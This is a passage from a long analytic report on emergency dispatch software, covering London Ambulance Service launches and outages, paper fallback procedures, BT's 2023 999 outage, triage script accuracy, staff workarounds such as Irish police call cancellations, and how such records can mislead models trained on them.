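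2. **Reliable information.** Dispatchers would get a second screen showing where each ambulance was and whether it was free, but they would still make the choice. At first, a radio operator would pass it on over an open channel, in case a nearer crew was about to become free. The screen would replace the handwritten notes only once it had proved reliable.
3. **Messages and proposals.** The system would send orders straight to terminals in the vehicles. It could also start proposing ambulances, but only as suggestions to dispatchers. If everyone came to trust the proposals completely, call-takers might eventually act on them when the ambulance was within about ten minutes.

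The software would record first, recommend later and decide last. The inquiry wanted some parts left until last, such as letting call-takers send ambulances. Each of these would make it harder for a person to catch a wrong entry in the record. The inquiry was not convinced that one of them, the London-wide pool, would ever be worth having.

The plan's weakness is that the inquiry asked for "total confidence" before the later steps but gave no way to measure it, apart from the near-perfect data it required for the most automated parts. Managers with a deadline can always say they are confident. They would find it harder to get around a numerical rule, for example that radio checks over a busy month must find 99 of every 100 ambulances where the screen shows them.

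London's replacement system went live in 1996. Tighe (1996) recalled that the British Computer Society had lobbied for a suitable professional to "pick up the pieces", and the inquiry had also asked for an experienced project manager. BTW Media reports that later research credited the turnaround to simple phased introduction, user involvement, realistic timing, prototypes, thorough testing and trust. Nearly all of these were missing in 1992, so we can't tell which mattered most by comparing the two launches.

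The new system, CTAK, started well and stayed in use until 2012. In 2006, however, a software upgrade caused it to crash nine times in two weeks, according to Digital Health's *London Ambulance IT down for five hours on NYD*. Like a switch to a new system, each upgrade needs its own tests and a way to return to the previous software.

### The failed switch of June 2011

The service decided in 2007 to replace CTAK because it considered the system unstable. It chose CommandPoint, made by the American company Northrop Grumman, and switched to it at 5 a.m. on 8 June 2011. At 10:07 the control room went over to paper. The board minutes in London Ambulance Service's *Trust Board* (2011) describe four faults:

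- The processors reached the limit of their capacity.
- The program connecting the server to the workstations kept failing and restarting, which cut some of them off.
- Some of the screens flickered.
- The automatic assignment of vehicles to incidents did not work properly.

The service had planned carefully and held practice runs, which staff liked. But the tests at the supplier's site had not shown how the connected systems would behave in live use. The control room was not particularly busy when the software failed, so a test at ordinary demand would not have been enough for the next attempt.

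Staff then wrote calls on paper and radioed the details to crews, according to a service statement quoted by Silicon UK. Managers decided to stay on paper until the evening, when they brought CTAK back, and the room was working normally again in the early hours of 9 June. Restoring the old software took much longer than the roughly five hours managers had needed to give up on the new one. In 1992, giving up on the new software took more than a day.

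Some patients waited more than three hours longer than they should have, according to Digital Health's *LAS plans for IT go-live and failure* (2012). One patient whose call was affected died, and investigators could not determine whether a faster response would have saved them. A heart patient faced a long delay because someone wrongly linked their call to a different one. That patient survived and made a legal claim.

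The investigation found that the service had no operational procedures for a critical system failure. Martin Flaherty, the deputy chief executive, disputed this at a board meeting in January 2012, saying that the control room had been able to work on paper and return to CTAK (London Ambulance Service, 2012). Both accounts may be right, because a service can have paper forms and a working old system without having decided who will order the return or how long staff should stay on paper first. Peter Suter, the director responsible for IT, told the same meeting that the main criticism was how long the room had been on paper.

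### The same product nine months later

After the failure, the project's managers chose a method they called "flip flop" testing. The whole control room would switch to CommandPoint for a limited time, handle real calls on it, and then switch back. Unlike a trial in one district, this tests the system under the load of the whole city. It also gives staff practice at switching back, which they might need to do in a hurry.

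By December 2011 the service had completed two technical switchovers, though Suter warned that these could not fully reproduce live conditions. London staff were also due to test the software at the supplier's site before delivery. London Ambulance Service's *Trust Board* (2012) shows that the board then turned the planned launch on 14 March into one more live run and moved the final switch to 28 March. The January minutes also record that control room managers asked to hold the third run over a weekend, when demand is higher, and that the board agreed. One director, Caroline Silver, worried that such an obvious point had come up so late.

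Live runs carry their own risk to patients. Each switch meant dispatching on paper for a period, which Flaherty acknowledged was slower. The service tried to keep these periods short and scheduled the weekend one for the early hours of Saturday.

The third run turned up five issues. The board approved the launch on condition that the service fixed each one, found an acceptable way to manage it, or gave it a lower priority (London Ambulance Service (2012)). Lowering the priority is reasonable if closer study shows that a problem is less serious than it looked, but it is also an easy way to meet a deadline while leaving a problem that still affects patients. The board left the final judgment to the chief operating officer, who was responsible for the service's day-to-day performance.

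CommandPoint went live at 3 a.m. on 28 March (Digital Health, *LAS gets CommandPoint live*, 2012). The service planned 30 days of extra support and kept CTAK available in case it had to switch back. A spokesperson told The Register that no hiccups had been reported (*London ambulances on second try with CommandPoint 999 software*, 2012). In May, Suter told the board that the launch had been a success and that the live runs had been "key to this success" (London Ambulance Service, 2012).

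Suter also said that performance had begun to recover, which implies that it had fallen. In March, one caller in twenty waited at least 29 seconds for an answer, compared with 9 seconds over the full year. The control room used the new software only in the earlier live runs and the last four days of March, so it may not explain all of that difference. The service met its eight-minute response target for 75.7% of the most urgent calls in the year to March, but for only 69.8% from the start of the new financial year to late May.

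HSJ's *All London Ambulance Service NHS Trust articles* lists a report that performance on life-threatening calls fell dramatically after the new software arrived. Flaherty instead pointed to a 20% rise in emergency calls. Both explanations fit the timing. Staff were also still learning the system. The supplier had expected them to be fully functional in two to four weeks, while Suter had allowed up to twelve weeks.

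Later figures would not have settled the question on their own, because on 1 June the service changed when the response clock started. Managers expected this change to improve reported performance by 4 to 5% without changing how long patients waited. Anyone comparing response times before and after the launch would have to recalculate them from the same starting point and, ideally, also compare London with services that had a similar rise in calls but kept their old software.

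CommandPoint had no failure on the scale of June 2011 in the first two months after its second launch. That is good evidence that this launch went better, but it doesn't show that the system was safe from then on. London's dispatch system failed again on New Year's Day 2017 (London Ambulance Service, *Report on the New Year's Day 2017 Computer Aided Dispatch system outage*, 2017).

### Did staging make the difference?

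The two CommandPoint launches are the most useful comparison because the product, the supplier and the old system were the same, so none of these can explain why the first launch failed and the second worked. But in the nine months between them, the supplier fixed faults and improved its tests, staff had more training, and an outside specialist reviewed the project. The repaired software might have worked in March 2012 even if London had switched in one step.

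The third live run is one fairly direct piece of evidence that such runs are useful. It revealed five issues that had remained after months of repairs and testing, and the board considered them serious enough to make its approval conditional on dealing with them. Without that run, staff would probably have discovered some of these issues only after the final switch.

But in 1992 the London service also found serious problems during months of partial use, and its managers went ahead regardless. They had already abandoned one system and missed a deadline for the second, and their only alternative was to return to a paper method that everyone considered inefficient. In 2012 it was much easier for the service to delay if a trial revealed problems, because its old system, CTAK, was tolerable. The service had concluded that CTAK could handle the Olympics that summer, which it expected to raise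 demand by 5.6% to 8.9%, and it planned to keep using CTAK until after the Games if the March launch failed.

Staff support probably helped too, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the software's quality. In 1992 many staff expected the system to fail, partly because they had watched it go wrong for months. After five difficult hours in June 2011, London's managers worried that staff would lose trust again. They decided to fix every remaining bug before the next attempt, including those that had seemed unimportant. One control room manager advised against going live again with workarounds. When the board moved the third live run to a weekend, one director supported the change partly because users had suggested it.

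The inquiry doubted that staff support could have saved the 1992 system, given how unfinished it was. It also thought no software company could have delivered a workable system in the time allowed. If that is right, careful staging would have kept the untested parts out of use while the ambulance service finished them or decided to buy something else, but it would not have produced a successful launch in October 1992.

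## When the software stops and staff return to paper

Dispatch software sometimes stops even after a careful launch. London's CommandPoint system had ten unplanned outages between December 2013 and November 2016, according to London Ambulance Service. They lasted from about half an hour to about seven hours, yet an independent review found that London had fewer outages than comparable organizations. *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage* (Solsaa, 2026) describes a more recent outage in Vermont that December.

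### Running a control room on cards

A fallback is the method a control room uses when its software is unavailable. Staff must be able to use it to continue calls already in progress, triage consistently, track the ambulances, and enter the paper records into the software afterwards. The *CAD Outage Paper Working Procedure* (2023) sets out how SECAmb, the ambulance service for England's south-east coast, does this.

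SECAmb keeps a constantly updated copy of the call lists on laptops in its control rooms. When CAD fails, staff print the lists and dispatchers use them to set up boards of cards. Without that copy, staff would have to reconstruct the queue from memory and call recordings.

Call-takers then open a standalone version of their usual triage software, so a patient with chest pain should get the same priority as before. They write the details on a card in capital letters. For a Category 1 call, as soon as the card has the minimum details, the call-taker holds it up next to a purple one, and a runner collects it while the call continues. The runner takes it to a "gate keeper", who stands between the call-takers and the dispatchers and sends back any card that lacks details such as an address or a callback number. A second runner carries it to the right dispatcher.

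When CAD fails, the triage software may be unavailable too. *CAD Failures* (2021), the TAMU EMS procedure at Texas A&M University, has staff move to a spare computer that can't run the triage software. They work out the triage code from printed cards and type it into CAD by hand. They start paper logs only if CAD won't run on the spare computer either.

SECAmb's crews report every change of status by radio. When CAD returns, dispatchers first mark crews on paper jobs as unavailable, because the software would otherwise treat them as free. Trained staff then enter the patients who still have no ambulance, starting with Category 2 in order of time, followed by Categories 3 and 4. Entries for patients who already had an ambulance can wait, because they are only for the record.

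Working on paper takes more staff and gets less done. SECAmb suspends training to free staff, may cancel breaks, and sends volunteer responders home. It also stops its usual clinical check of Category 3 and 4 calls because too few clinicians are available, so more of these patients may wait for an ambulance they don't need. Clinicians who work from home have to come in. During a network failure that NHS England describes in a case study, some remote workers could not come in because they were isolating, they had to collect children, or the site had no space for them.

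Cards are also no use without telephones. In November 2021 the East of England's ambulance service lost its dispatch software and telephones at the same time, and neighboring services took its 999 calls (EEAST (2021)). Oakland, California, lost both, along with its internet connection, in October 2026, according to Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026). HMP Global Learning Network's *When systems fail* warns that digital tools that share a network or power supply often fail together, and that most ambulances no longer carry the map books once used as a backup.

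### Two slow failures in London

Shortly after 2 a.m. on 4 November 1992, while London's control room was using the semi-manual method, the system slowed down and then locked up because its server had run out of memory. Staff restarted their workstations, as the supplier had taught them to do when screens froze, but the fault was in the shared server. They could no longer print the calls in the system or use it to send out ambulances, and the untested standby did not take over. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry reported that staff listened to the voice recordings until they had accounted for every call, then switched to paper and dispatched ambulances by radio and telephone. Few patients were affected because the night was quiet.

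The inquiry thought conventional testing would probably have missed the fault, which used up a little memory with each dispatch. London took roughly 30,000 emergency calls in the three weeks before the crash. If each call led to one dispatch, a test with 300 dispatches would have used about 1% of the memory that the fault eventually consumed. Anyone who checked the server's free memory every day would have seen it falling, but London had no full-time network manager, although the hardware supplier had recommended one early that year.

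The failure on New Year's Day 2017 took 18 months to develop. A software upgrade had stopped the database from properly emptying its "Recycle Bin", which holds deleted data. Under the heaviest load of the year, managing the bin took up all the system's resources. CAD slowed shortly after midnight and was offline by 12:30 a.m.

Staff switched to paper forms and a card index that followed the same triage rules as the software. This was much slower. London regularly gets more than 2,500 calls between midnight and 6 a.m. on New Year's Day, compared with 700 to 800 on a normal night. Staff concentrated on finding the sickest patients and sent some low-risk callers to NHS 111, the non-emergency line, but they could not keep up with the calls.

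The service declared a major incident and asked neighboring ambulance services for help, but they were busy too and could do little. London then had calls redirected automatically to other emergency services. They answered and triaged 494 calls, about a fifth of the number London usually gets in those six hours, but London still sent the ambulances.

Engineers had CAD running again within 90 minutes, but returning to normal took another four hours. Staff had to enter the paper records while new calls kept arriving. At the usual New Year rate, about 600 calls would have come in during those 90 minutes.

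London Ambulance Service investigated one death. The caller had said the patient was conscious and breathing, so the call-taker chose the second-highest priority, for which the target was to reach 75% of patients within eight minutes. No ambulance could go straight away. The call-taker stayed on the line and raised the priority when the patient suddenly got worse. An ambulance arrived 12 minutes later, but the patient had died. The service said that the number of calls and manual dispatch had potentially delayed treatment, and it left the coroner to judge the effect of the delay. Some patients with that priority would have waited on New Year's night even if the software had worked, so it is unclear how much of the delay the outage caused.

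The service found no other significant harm and noted that nobody had called the helpline it set up for people who thought the outage had affected them. The lack of calls is weak evidence that there was no other harm, because a patient whose ambulance was delayed on New Year's Eve would have had little reason to suspect the software.

### Paper on an ordinary day

On 26 April 2017 the service took CAD down overnight to install overdue fixes. Tests during the installation showed that the update had not fully worked, so engineers restored the previous version and staff stayed on paper until 1:30 p.m. the next day. The service reported no measurable delay in answering calls or sending ambulances. It diverted no calls, and nobody reported a patient safety incident. A later review with the supplier found that they had not tested the update adequately beforehand.

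Demand explains part of the difference from New Year's Day. London's normal daily total works out at about 240 calls an hour outside the small hours, while the New Year rate is over 400. The paper method clearly could not handle the New Year rate, but it can handle the normal rate if the April account is right. Software that runs out of resources is most likely to fail when demand is high, which is also when paper is least adequate.

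Preparation probably mattered as well. In April staff knew they would be on paper, and the service had been through another planned shutdown in February. The failed switch of June 2011 put the control room on paper without warning, and some patients faced long delays although demand was ordinary. London Ambulance Service's *Equality Impact Assessment* (2011), written that September, shows that until then the service had taught its paper method only through onsite training. It then wrote a detailed procedure and held four workshops where staff could raise concerns. But the two days also differ in other ways. In 2011 the software had been failing before staff gave it up, so the records they took over were probably in worse shape.

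### BT's failed switch to its backup

A backup computer can spare staff most of the work of running on paper, but only if they can start it. BT's 999 service had trouble starting its backup on Sunday 25 June 2023.

At 6:24 a.m., some calls began to drop as BT's operators transferred them to the emergency services. According to BT Group, the service ran on three groups of servers, each able to carry all the calls, but no alarm showed which group was at fault. At 7:25, staff decided to move everything to the backup. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, reports in *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024) that the attempt failed because the instructions were poorly documented and the team didn't know the process.

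A fault that had affected some calls was now a total outage. BT's engineers took about 15 minutes to realize that the transfer had failed. They then put one of the three original server groups back into service, which turned out to be the faulty one. The backup started taking calls from landlines at 8:37 and from mobile phones at 8:50.

Even then, the backup struggled with demand and did not supply callers' locations automatically. According to Parallel Parliament's *Emergency Communications Debate* (2023), BT's operators had to ask for them using a changed script, and ambulance, police and fire control rooms also had to ask more questions. BT did not finish moving calls back to its main system until 4:56 p.m.

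Ofcom counted nearly 14,000 failed attempts by 12,392 callers to reach 999 during BT's outage. The emergency services confirmed no cases of serious harm. Ofcom fined BT £17.5 million, which included a 30% reduction because BT admitted liability and settled. Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023) found that BT lacked clearly defined, tested procedures and an adequate backup system.

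The UK government's *Public Emergency Call Service disruption, Sunday 25 June 2023* (2024) attributed the failed transfer largely to the complexity of the process, which BT has since simplified. A team that had practiced the transfer on a quiet night would probably have found the unclear steps. The review also found that BT and the control rooms tested their plans regularly, but often separately, and recommended an exercise involving all of them.

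### How often staff practice

London's control room staff seldom worked on paper. The service shut CAD down deliberately to test its plans three times in 2014 and twice in 2015, and it lists no such test for 2016. It has five shift teams, so each team had one test on average in three years. The ten unplanned outages add up to about 33 hours. Spread evenly, that is less than seven hours on paper per team over almost three years, and staff would have had even less practice if the software had been more reliable.

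Two recommendations after the 2017 failure were to hold at least five planned shutdowns every two years, enough for each team to work through one, and to make shutdowns part of the preparations for events such as New Year's Eve. London planned to put every team through a paper exercise that year. SECAmb gave its existing staff an eight-hour training day on its current method and provides an annual refresher. Some services have broader commitments, such as the several exercises a year promised in South Central Ambulance Service's *Exercise Policy* (2022), but an exercise about a flood or a train crash would not give call-takers practice at filling in cards.

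It is hard to say whether once a year is enough, because London's reviewers did not measure how well staff worked on paper as time passed since their last session. The evidence that skills fade is indirect. London's staff had forgotten much of their training by the time of the October 1992 switch. BT's team was unfamiliar with its own recovery process, though it may never have learned it properly. In 2017 London's staff had been trained regularly to work on paper, but the reviewers still asked for refreshers.

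They also asked for laminated cards listing the details that every form needs, which had helped after an earlier outage, and for managers to check forms during the shift. These measures help even if people have forgotten their training. A service could measure how much staff forget by recording, at each drill, how long each form took, what was missing, and when the person filling it in had last worked on paper.

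### When only the model stops

Staff will notice a frozen screen, but they may not notice when a learning system stops while the rest of CAD keeps working. If a model monitors calls and raises an alert when it detects a cardiac arrest, the call-taker sees no alert whether the model is down or has detected nothing. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest model has had downtime.

Counting alerts is a slow way to notice that a model has stopped working. If a service gets 1,000 calls a day at a steady average rate, and uses the invented tool from the first section, which raises 67 alerts per 1,000 calls, gaps of more than an hour between alerts would occur by chance about four times a day. An alarm that went off after an hour without alerts would therefore nearly always be false. Gaps of more than three hours would occur by chance only about once every two months, but if the service waits that long, about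 125 calls will have gone through without the model, including two or three true emergencies.

Playing a recorded test call to the model every few minutes would reveal a complete stop much sooner. Engineers would also need to check that every real call had produced a result, because the test would still pass if only the audio from one row of telephones had stopped reaching the model.

Wrong output is harder to spot than missing output. A model that ranks waiting patients will normally produce a ranking even when some of its inputs are missing. If someone reworded a scripted answer in the interview software, the Swedish model might treat that answer as missing and still score every patient. To catch this, someone would have to compare recent inputs and scores with those from before the change.

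When the Swedish model stops, staff still have the nurses' priorities and can choose among the patients themselves. If the whole of CAD stops, a learned model is harder to replace than fixed rules. London could put its triage rules on a card index, but nobody can work through the model's thousands of weighted inputs by hand, so staff would have to order the queue by a different method from the one in use a minute earlier. A service could print the last ranking, marked with the time, and use it until a clinician had reviewed the patients, but it would soon be out of date.

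Staff who work with a model every day may also get worse at doing its task unaided, just as they lose skill at working on paper. Managers could switch the model off for scheduled shifts to keep staff in practice and see how well they do without it. Patients on those shifts would lose any benefit the model provides, so the safest time would be quiet periods with extra clinicians on duty.

Practice won't help if there are too few people. Suppose a service lets software answer a third of its calls and cuts its call-takers by a third. When the software stops, each remaining call-taker faces 50% more calls than usual. If CAD has failed too, the service must also find staff to act as runners and gate keepers, and every call takes longer.

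## Question scripts that set priority, and how staff work around them

SECAmb's call-takers use triage software that turns a caller's answers into a priority by fixed rules, and they keep using it when CAD fails. The rules are deliberately cautious, and staff often find ways around them. These workarounds affect how well the priorities fit the patients, and they show up in the records that engineers use to train learning systems.

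### From answers to a priority

The Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS) is common in English-speaking countries. The call-taker first picks the patient's main problem from a numbered list, then reads out scripted questions about it. The answers determine a letter from A, the least severe, to E, and usually a further number. Each ambulance service decides what response to send for each code.

Suppose the father with chest pain is 62, and his daughter has reached a service that uses MPDS. The call-taker selects chest pain, which is number 10. The daughter says he is alert, breathing normally and his usual color, isn't clammy, and has never had a heart attack or angina. These answers produce the code 10-C-3, according to *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (2025), by Scott, Clawson and colleagues, whose organization maintains MPDS.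 The standard response is one ambulance with an advanced crew, driving without lights and sirens. If she says he is clammy, the code falls in the 10-D group, and the ambulance uses lights and sirens.

Callers don't always give clear answers. If a caller says the patient is a bit sweaty but the room is hot, the call-taker still has to enter an answer, and whether the ambulance uses its siren depends on it.

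The choice of main problem matters too, because it determines which questions come next. *The accuracy of medical dispatch* (Bohm and Kurland, 2018) describes a study of confirmed strokes in which the main problem was recorded as "sick person" for more than one in ten patients and as a fall for another one in ten.

England's non-emergency line, NHS 111, and some ambulance services use a different product, NHS Pathways. According to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, the call-taker keeps asking questions until they reach a symptom they can't safely rule out. The software, which isn't meant to diagnose, then gives a *disposition*, a type of care and a time limit for getting it. Vague answers tend to lead to more urgent care because they don't rule anything out.

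### How often the priority is wrong

Measured error rates depend heavily on which later event or assessment researchers compare the priority with. The table lists several large studies, newest first. *Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin and colleagues, 2025) covers ambulance dispatches in Quebec, *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) covers NHS 111, and *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* covers injured patients in Oslo. Two English studies cover callers with suspected COVID-19. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* used NHS 111 calls, and *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* used calls to Yorkshire's ambulance service. The figures for Perth, Australia, come from Bohm and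 Kurland's review.

In the table, over-triage is the share of patients without the sign of urgent need who got a high priority. Under-triage is the share of patients with that sign who got a low priority.

| Calls | Sign of urgent need | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96,099 ambulance dispatches, Quebec | Paramedics chose urgent or immediate transport | 75% | 6% |
| 98,946 NHS 111 calls, England | Patient went to an emergency department within 24 hours | 70% | 22% |
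| 3,633 trauma patients, Oslo | High injury severity score | 89% | 15% |
| 40,261 NHS 111 calls, suspected COVID-19 | Death or organ support within 30 days | 38% | 26% |
| 12,653 ambulance service callers, suspected COVID-19 | Death or organ support within 30 days | 83% | 5% |
| 211,473 ambulance dispatches, Perth | Paramedics judged the patient time-critical on leaving the scene | 51% | 7% |

Most of these services accept a lot of over-triage to keep under-triage low. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* found the same tendency in Finland. The exact rates are hard to compare. A COVID-19 patient could be fairly well during the call and need a ventilator a week later, which no script could have detected. The Nordic countries also mostly use written criteria that leave more of the interview to the call-taker, so Oslo's figures are weak evidence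 about a full script.

Researchers also calculate the rates in different ways. Published over-triage rates range from 23.4% to 78%, according to *A classification model for the telephonic triage of low acuity abdominal complaints*. One Swiss study in Bohm and Kurland's review reported 78% over-triage and 4.6% under-triage, as shares of high-priority and low-priority dispatches respectively. The same results would be 52% and 14% if calculated as in the table. The service had given low priority to one in seven severely ill patients, even though only about one in 22 low-priority patients was severely ill. Bohm and Kurland rated the evidence as low or very low in quality, and only one of the 18 studies they reviewed was prospective, following calls forward instead of looking back through records.

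The Quebec study shows the trade-off between under-triage and over-triage most clearly. The region uses MPDS codes but sets its own priority for each. In June 2023 an expert committee raised the priority of 102 codes and lowered 24. Between 2022 and 2023, under-triage fell from 5.6% to 4.5% and over-triage rose from 74.4% to 77.4%. Per 1,000 patients, about 2 fewer were under-triaged and 24 more were over-triaged. More than 90% of the urgent dispatches for falls, back pain, abdominal pain and psychiatric problems went to patients whom paramedics found stable. Under-triage was highest for allergic reactions, diabetes, heart problems and overdoses.

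Scott and colleagues objected that Nicoletta and colleagues counted three MPDS levels as "urgent" although they call for different responses. They also argued that a patient who turns out to be stable may still have needed a quick assessment, such as someone over 35 with chest pain. The general point is fair, but the example doesn't apply to this study, because Quebec's paramedics list chest pain in patients over 35 as potentially unstable, and Nicoletta and colleagues counted those patients as urgent. Grouping the levels also doesn't explain most of the over-triage. Even at Quebec's top level, for immediate threats to life, paramedics found 51% of the patients stable.

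The true over-triage rate in Quebec may be even higher, because the study left out 30,971 calls that ended in a cancellation or a refusal to travel, and many of those patients were probably not very ill.

Sexton and colleagues compared NHS Pathways with clinicians, usually nurses using different software, who called each patient back and triaged them again. If high priority means care within two hours, the clinicians' over-triage rate was 13%, against 70% for Pathways, but their under-triage rate was 51%, against 22%. The clinicians also missed more of the sickest patients. They recommended care within an hour for 23% of those whom hospital staff put in the two most urgent groups, while Pathways did so for 53%.

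The comparison has two weaknesses. Some patients went to hospital because the clinician told them to, which makes the clinicians look more accurate. The study also left out callers whom NHS 111 had sent straight to emergency care, and they probably included many of the sickest.

Leaving aside the most extreme 5% of clinicians, the odds of giving a low priority to a patient who was then admitted to hospital differed about 16-fold from one clinician to another, even after the researchers adjusted for symptoms, age and other factors. Staff can use the same software very differently, so all of these accuracy figures reflect both the rules and the people applying them.

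### Leaving or overruling the script

For *Using computer decision support systems in NHS emergency and urgent care* (2013), Pope, Halford and colleagues spent nearly 500 hours watching staff use one triage program in three English services: an ambulance control room, a new urgent care line, and an out-of-hours family doctor service. The paper doesn't name the program, but it later supported NHS 111, which uses NHS Pathways. Most of the call-takers had no clinical background. Those in the ambulance service had 12 days of training on the software.

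By design, call-takers could reword questions and use prompts to probe for detail. This can make answers more accurate. For example, a caller who doesn't know what "clammy" means may be able to say whether the patient's skin feels damp. The ambulance service audited calls, but its auditors let call-takers adapt the wording and use some of their own knowledge.

Other departures changed the outcome. One ambulance call-taker sent an ambulance to an anxious elderly woman although the software had not recommended one. The woman had trouble hearing and speaking, had already talked to two services, and would otherwise have had to explain everything to a third. The call-taker called the override "naughty" and said that "sometimes you let your heart rule your head". She also justified it by saying she hadn't overridden the software recently.

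In the urgent care service, a call-taker received an instruction from the software to send an ambulance within 19 minutes, but the patient refused the ambulance. The call-taker consulted a clinical supervisor, used the "early exit" function to leave the script, and booked her an appointment at a clinic that evening.

Call-takers at the out-of-hours service used early exit more routinely. They had always arranged for callers to see a doctor and thought callers wanted this. If the software seemed likely to recommend seeing a pharmacist within three days, some left the script early and booked an appointment instead. Managers also let them skip the script for dying patients, who might be unable to answer detailed questions about their pain and would need a prompt visit anyway.

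An override or early exit is visible in the record because the outcome doesn't match the software's recommendation. A call-taker could get the same outcome less visibly by choosing the answer that leads to it. If the father is not clammy but sounds terrible in the background, a worried call-taker can enter "clammy" and get the 10-D response. The record then looks like an ordinary call about a clammy patient. Pope and colleagues' examples are of staff leaving or overruling the script, so they don't show how often staff choose answers this way.

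Staff steer other automated decisions too, as when Swedish dispatchers repeated a trial's randomization.

### London's crews and the charge of misuse

London's managers constantly blamed the 1992 system's problems on "wilful misuse" by ambulance crews, who sometimes took a different vehicle from the one assigned or did not press their status buttons.

Crews had reasons to dislike the system. Ambulance stations could previously choose which of their crews to send. The software ignored crews' home stations, so crews often worked in unfamiliar areas and had a long drive back at the end of a shift. Managers thought the old practices were outdated and expected the software to end them, but a station could still send another crew, and a crew could still fail to acknowledge an order. The South West Thames Regional Health Authority inquiry called managers "misguided or naive" for thinking that software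 could change such habits by itself.

The inquiry found no direct evidence of deliberate misuse, but it did find circumstantial evidence, including signs of damage to the vehicle tracking equipment. The supplier, however, said it had met no more resistance in London than elsewhere. The inquiry thought a few crews had probably tried to confuse the system by not reporting their status properly, but that this was no worse a problem than faulty radio transmission. Misuse was at most one of many causes of the collapse. The feedback loops involved would have magnified the effect of missing reports, whatever the reason they were missing.

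Managers could not have told from a gap in the dispatch records whether a crew had ignored the button, forgotten it or pressed it in a radio blackspot. Treating every gap as misconduct would have left the radio faults in place and given crews another reason to distrust the system.

### Cancelled calls in Ireland

Ireland's police, the Garda Síochána, discovered in October 2020 that staff had been closing incidents in the dispatch system too early. Closing an incident normally created an entry in a separate records system, PULSE, which led to an investigation or other follow-up. Closing an incident as "cancelled", or with certain other codes, created no entry. Penman (2021), in *Interim Update on the Preliminary Examination of the Garda Síochána CAD Review*, found that some officers had attended an incident, helped the victim and then asked the dispatcher to cancel it, which spared them the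 follow-up work.

From January 2019 to October 2020, staff cancelled 202,931 of 1,445,161 incidents, or 14%, according to Garda Síochána's *CAD Incident Review Briefing* (2021). Many cancellations were legitimate, such as those for duplicate calls and false alarms. But under police rules, staff must never cancel a domestic violence call, even if the caller asks. The cancelled incidents included 3,120 related to domestic violence or sexual assault, and reviewers assumed that 65% of these cancellations, about 2,000, were invalid.

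By October 2021, the police had linked 114 recorded crimes to the incidents they were reviewing. These included 63 assaults and 34 breaches of court orders that protect people from abusers. By then, some of the crimes were too old to prosecute.

Penman (2022) compared recordings of calls with what staff had entered in a second review, *Final Report on the Examination of the Garda Síochána review*. He chose calls that were likely to show problems, so his findings don't show how common the errors were. In one case, a distressed caller said that her partner had stolen her property. Penman thought she could be understood, but the call-taker wrote "caller highly intoxicated, not making much sense", left out the partner and the theft, and closed the call as a request for information.

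Another caller reported domestic abuse and then rang back to cancel. The police did not go, and four hours later the same caller reported an assault. Penman could not tell whether an earlier visit would have prevented it. He traced no serious harm directly to the handling of the calls he sampled, but he could not rule it out where nobody had identified the caller or victim.

The police tried to block the workaround, but staff continued to get around the controls. On 2 November 2020, the police restricted cancellation to supervisors. Some staff still cancelled incidents by typing an "X" in another field, a method they had learned in training, until a software change prevented it in December. The police also replaced the "information" code with several new ones, but the code for intelligence received did not create a PULSE entry either. By October 2021, staff had closed 19,709 incidents with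 that code, although the police believed that relatively few of these closures were improper. In September 2021, the police discovered another way around the controls in Dublin.

In June 2021 the police had called their fix effective because the share of incidents closed as cancelled had fallen from 14% to 6%. That share can fall because staff handle more incidents properly, or because they close them without follow-up under another label. Penman criticized the police for relying on supervisors who did not have time to check every incident, and for doing little early on to ask staff why they were cancelling. The Policing Authority, which oversees the force, has since reported that the force had carried out 12 of his 16 recommendations.

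### Repairing a rule or hiding a problem

Some workarounds make up for a bad rule. When out-of-hours staff skipped the script because a patient was dying, they spared the patient pointless questions, and managers knew and agreed. If such exceptions are common, the service can change the rule. Other workarounds hide a problem. The Irish cancellations made it look as if no victim needed follow-up, so nobody had a reason to check.

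Good intentions don't determine which kind a workaround is. A call-taker who records that a father is clammy when he isn't may get him a faster ambulance, but the false entry keeps the service from seeing that its script gives patients like him too low a priority. The early exits at the out-of-hours service are a mixed case. Callers got the appointments they wanted, but sicker patients might have needed them, and doctors had less reason to fix the script if they didn't know how often staff left it.

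A control room can reduce the need for call-takers to invent symptoms by letting them overrule the software in a few seconds and pick a reason from a short list. Strict limits on overrides could have the opposite effect. The call-taker who said that she hadn't done an override recently seemed to feel that she was allowed only a certain number. If she had already used them up, entering a false answer would have been the easier way to send the ambulance.

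### What a model learns from these records

A model trained on dispatch records learns from the answers that staff entered, not from the patient's actual condition. As long as staff keep the same habits, this may do little harm. An invented example shows what can happen when the habits change. Suppose a service has records of 1,000 chest-pain calls:

| Patient's condition | Entry in the record | Patients | Heart attacks |
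|---|---|---|---|
| Clammy | Clammy | 100 | 30 |
| Not clammy, but the call-taker is worried | Clammy | 100 | 10 |
| Not clammy | Not clammy | 800 | 8 |

A model that uses only this entry will estimate the risk of a heart attack at 20% for patients recorded as "clammy" (40 of 200) and 1% for the rest. Those averages are right as long as the same call-takers make the entries. Suppose the service replaces them with an automated interviewer that records callers' answers literally. The model will still estimate 20% for the truly clammy patients, whose risk is 30%. It will estimate only 1% for patients who aren't clammy but would have worried a call-taker, whose risk is 10%, because they are now recorded as "not clammy". The call-takers' false entries reflected how ill those patients sounded, which the new system doesn't record.

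A careful developer who discouraged false entries after training the model might make it less accurate until someone retrained it, even though the records would become more truthful.

Errors in the outcome that a model is trained to predict are harder to detect. Suppose a developer uses the Irish closing codes to build a model that predicts which calls need no police visit. About 2,000 calls about domestic violence or sexual assault would appear as examples of rightly cancelled calls. If the developer tests the model on other calls from the same records, the model will score well for repeating the mistake. A model that works from call audio doesn't rely on typed answers, but it has the same problem if its developers take the correct outcome from the closing code.

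Vehicle records can mislead a model in a similar way. If crews wait to press "available" until they are close to their home station, a model will learn that jobs far from home take longer than they do. It may then avoid giving crews distant jobs, as the crews wanted, even though nobody has decided that this is good for patients.

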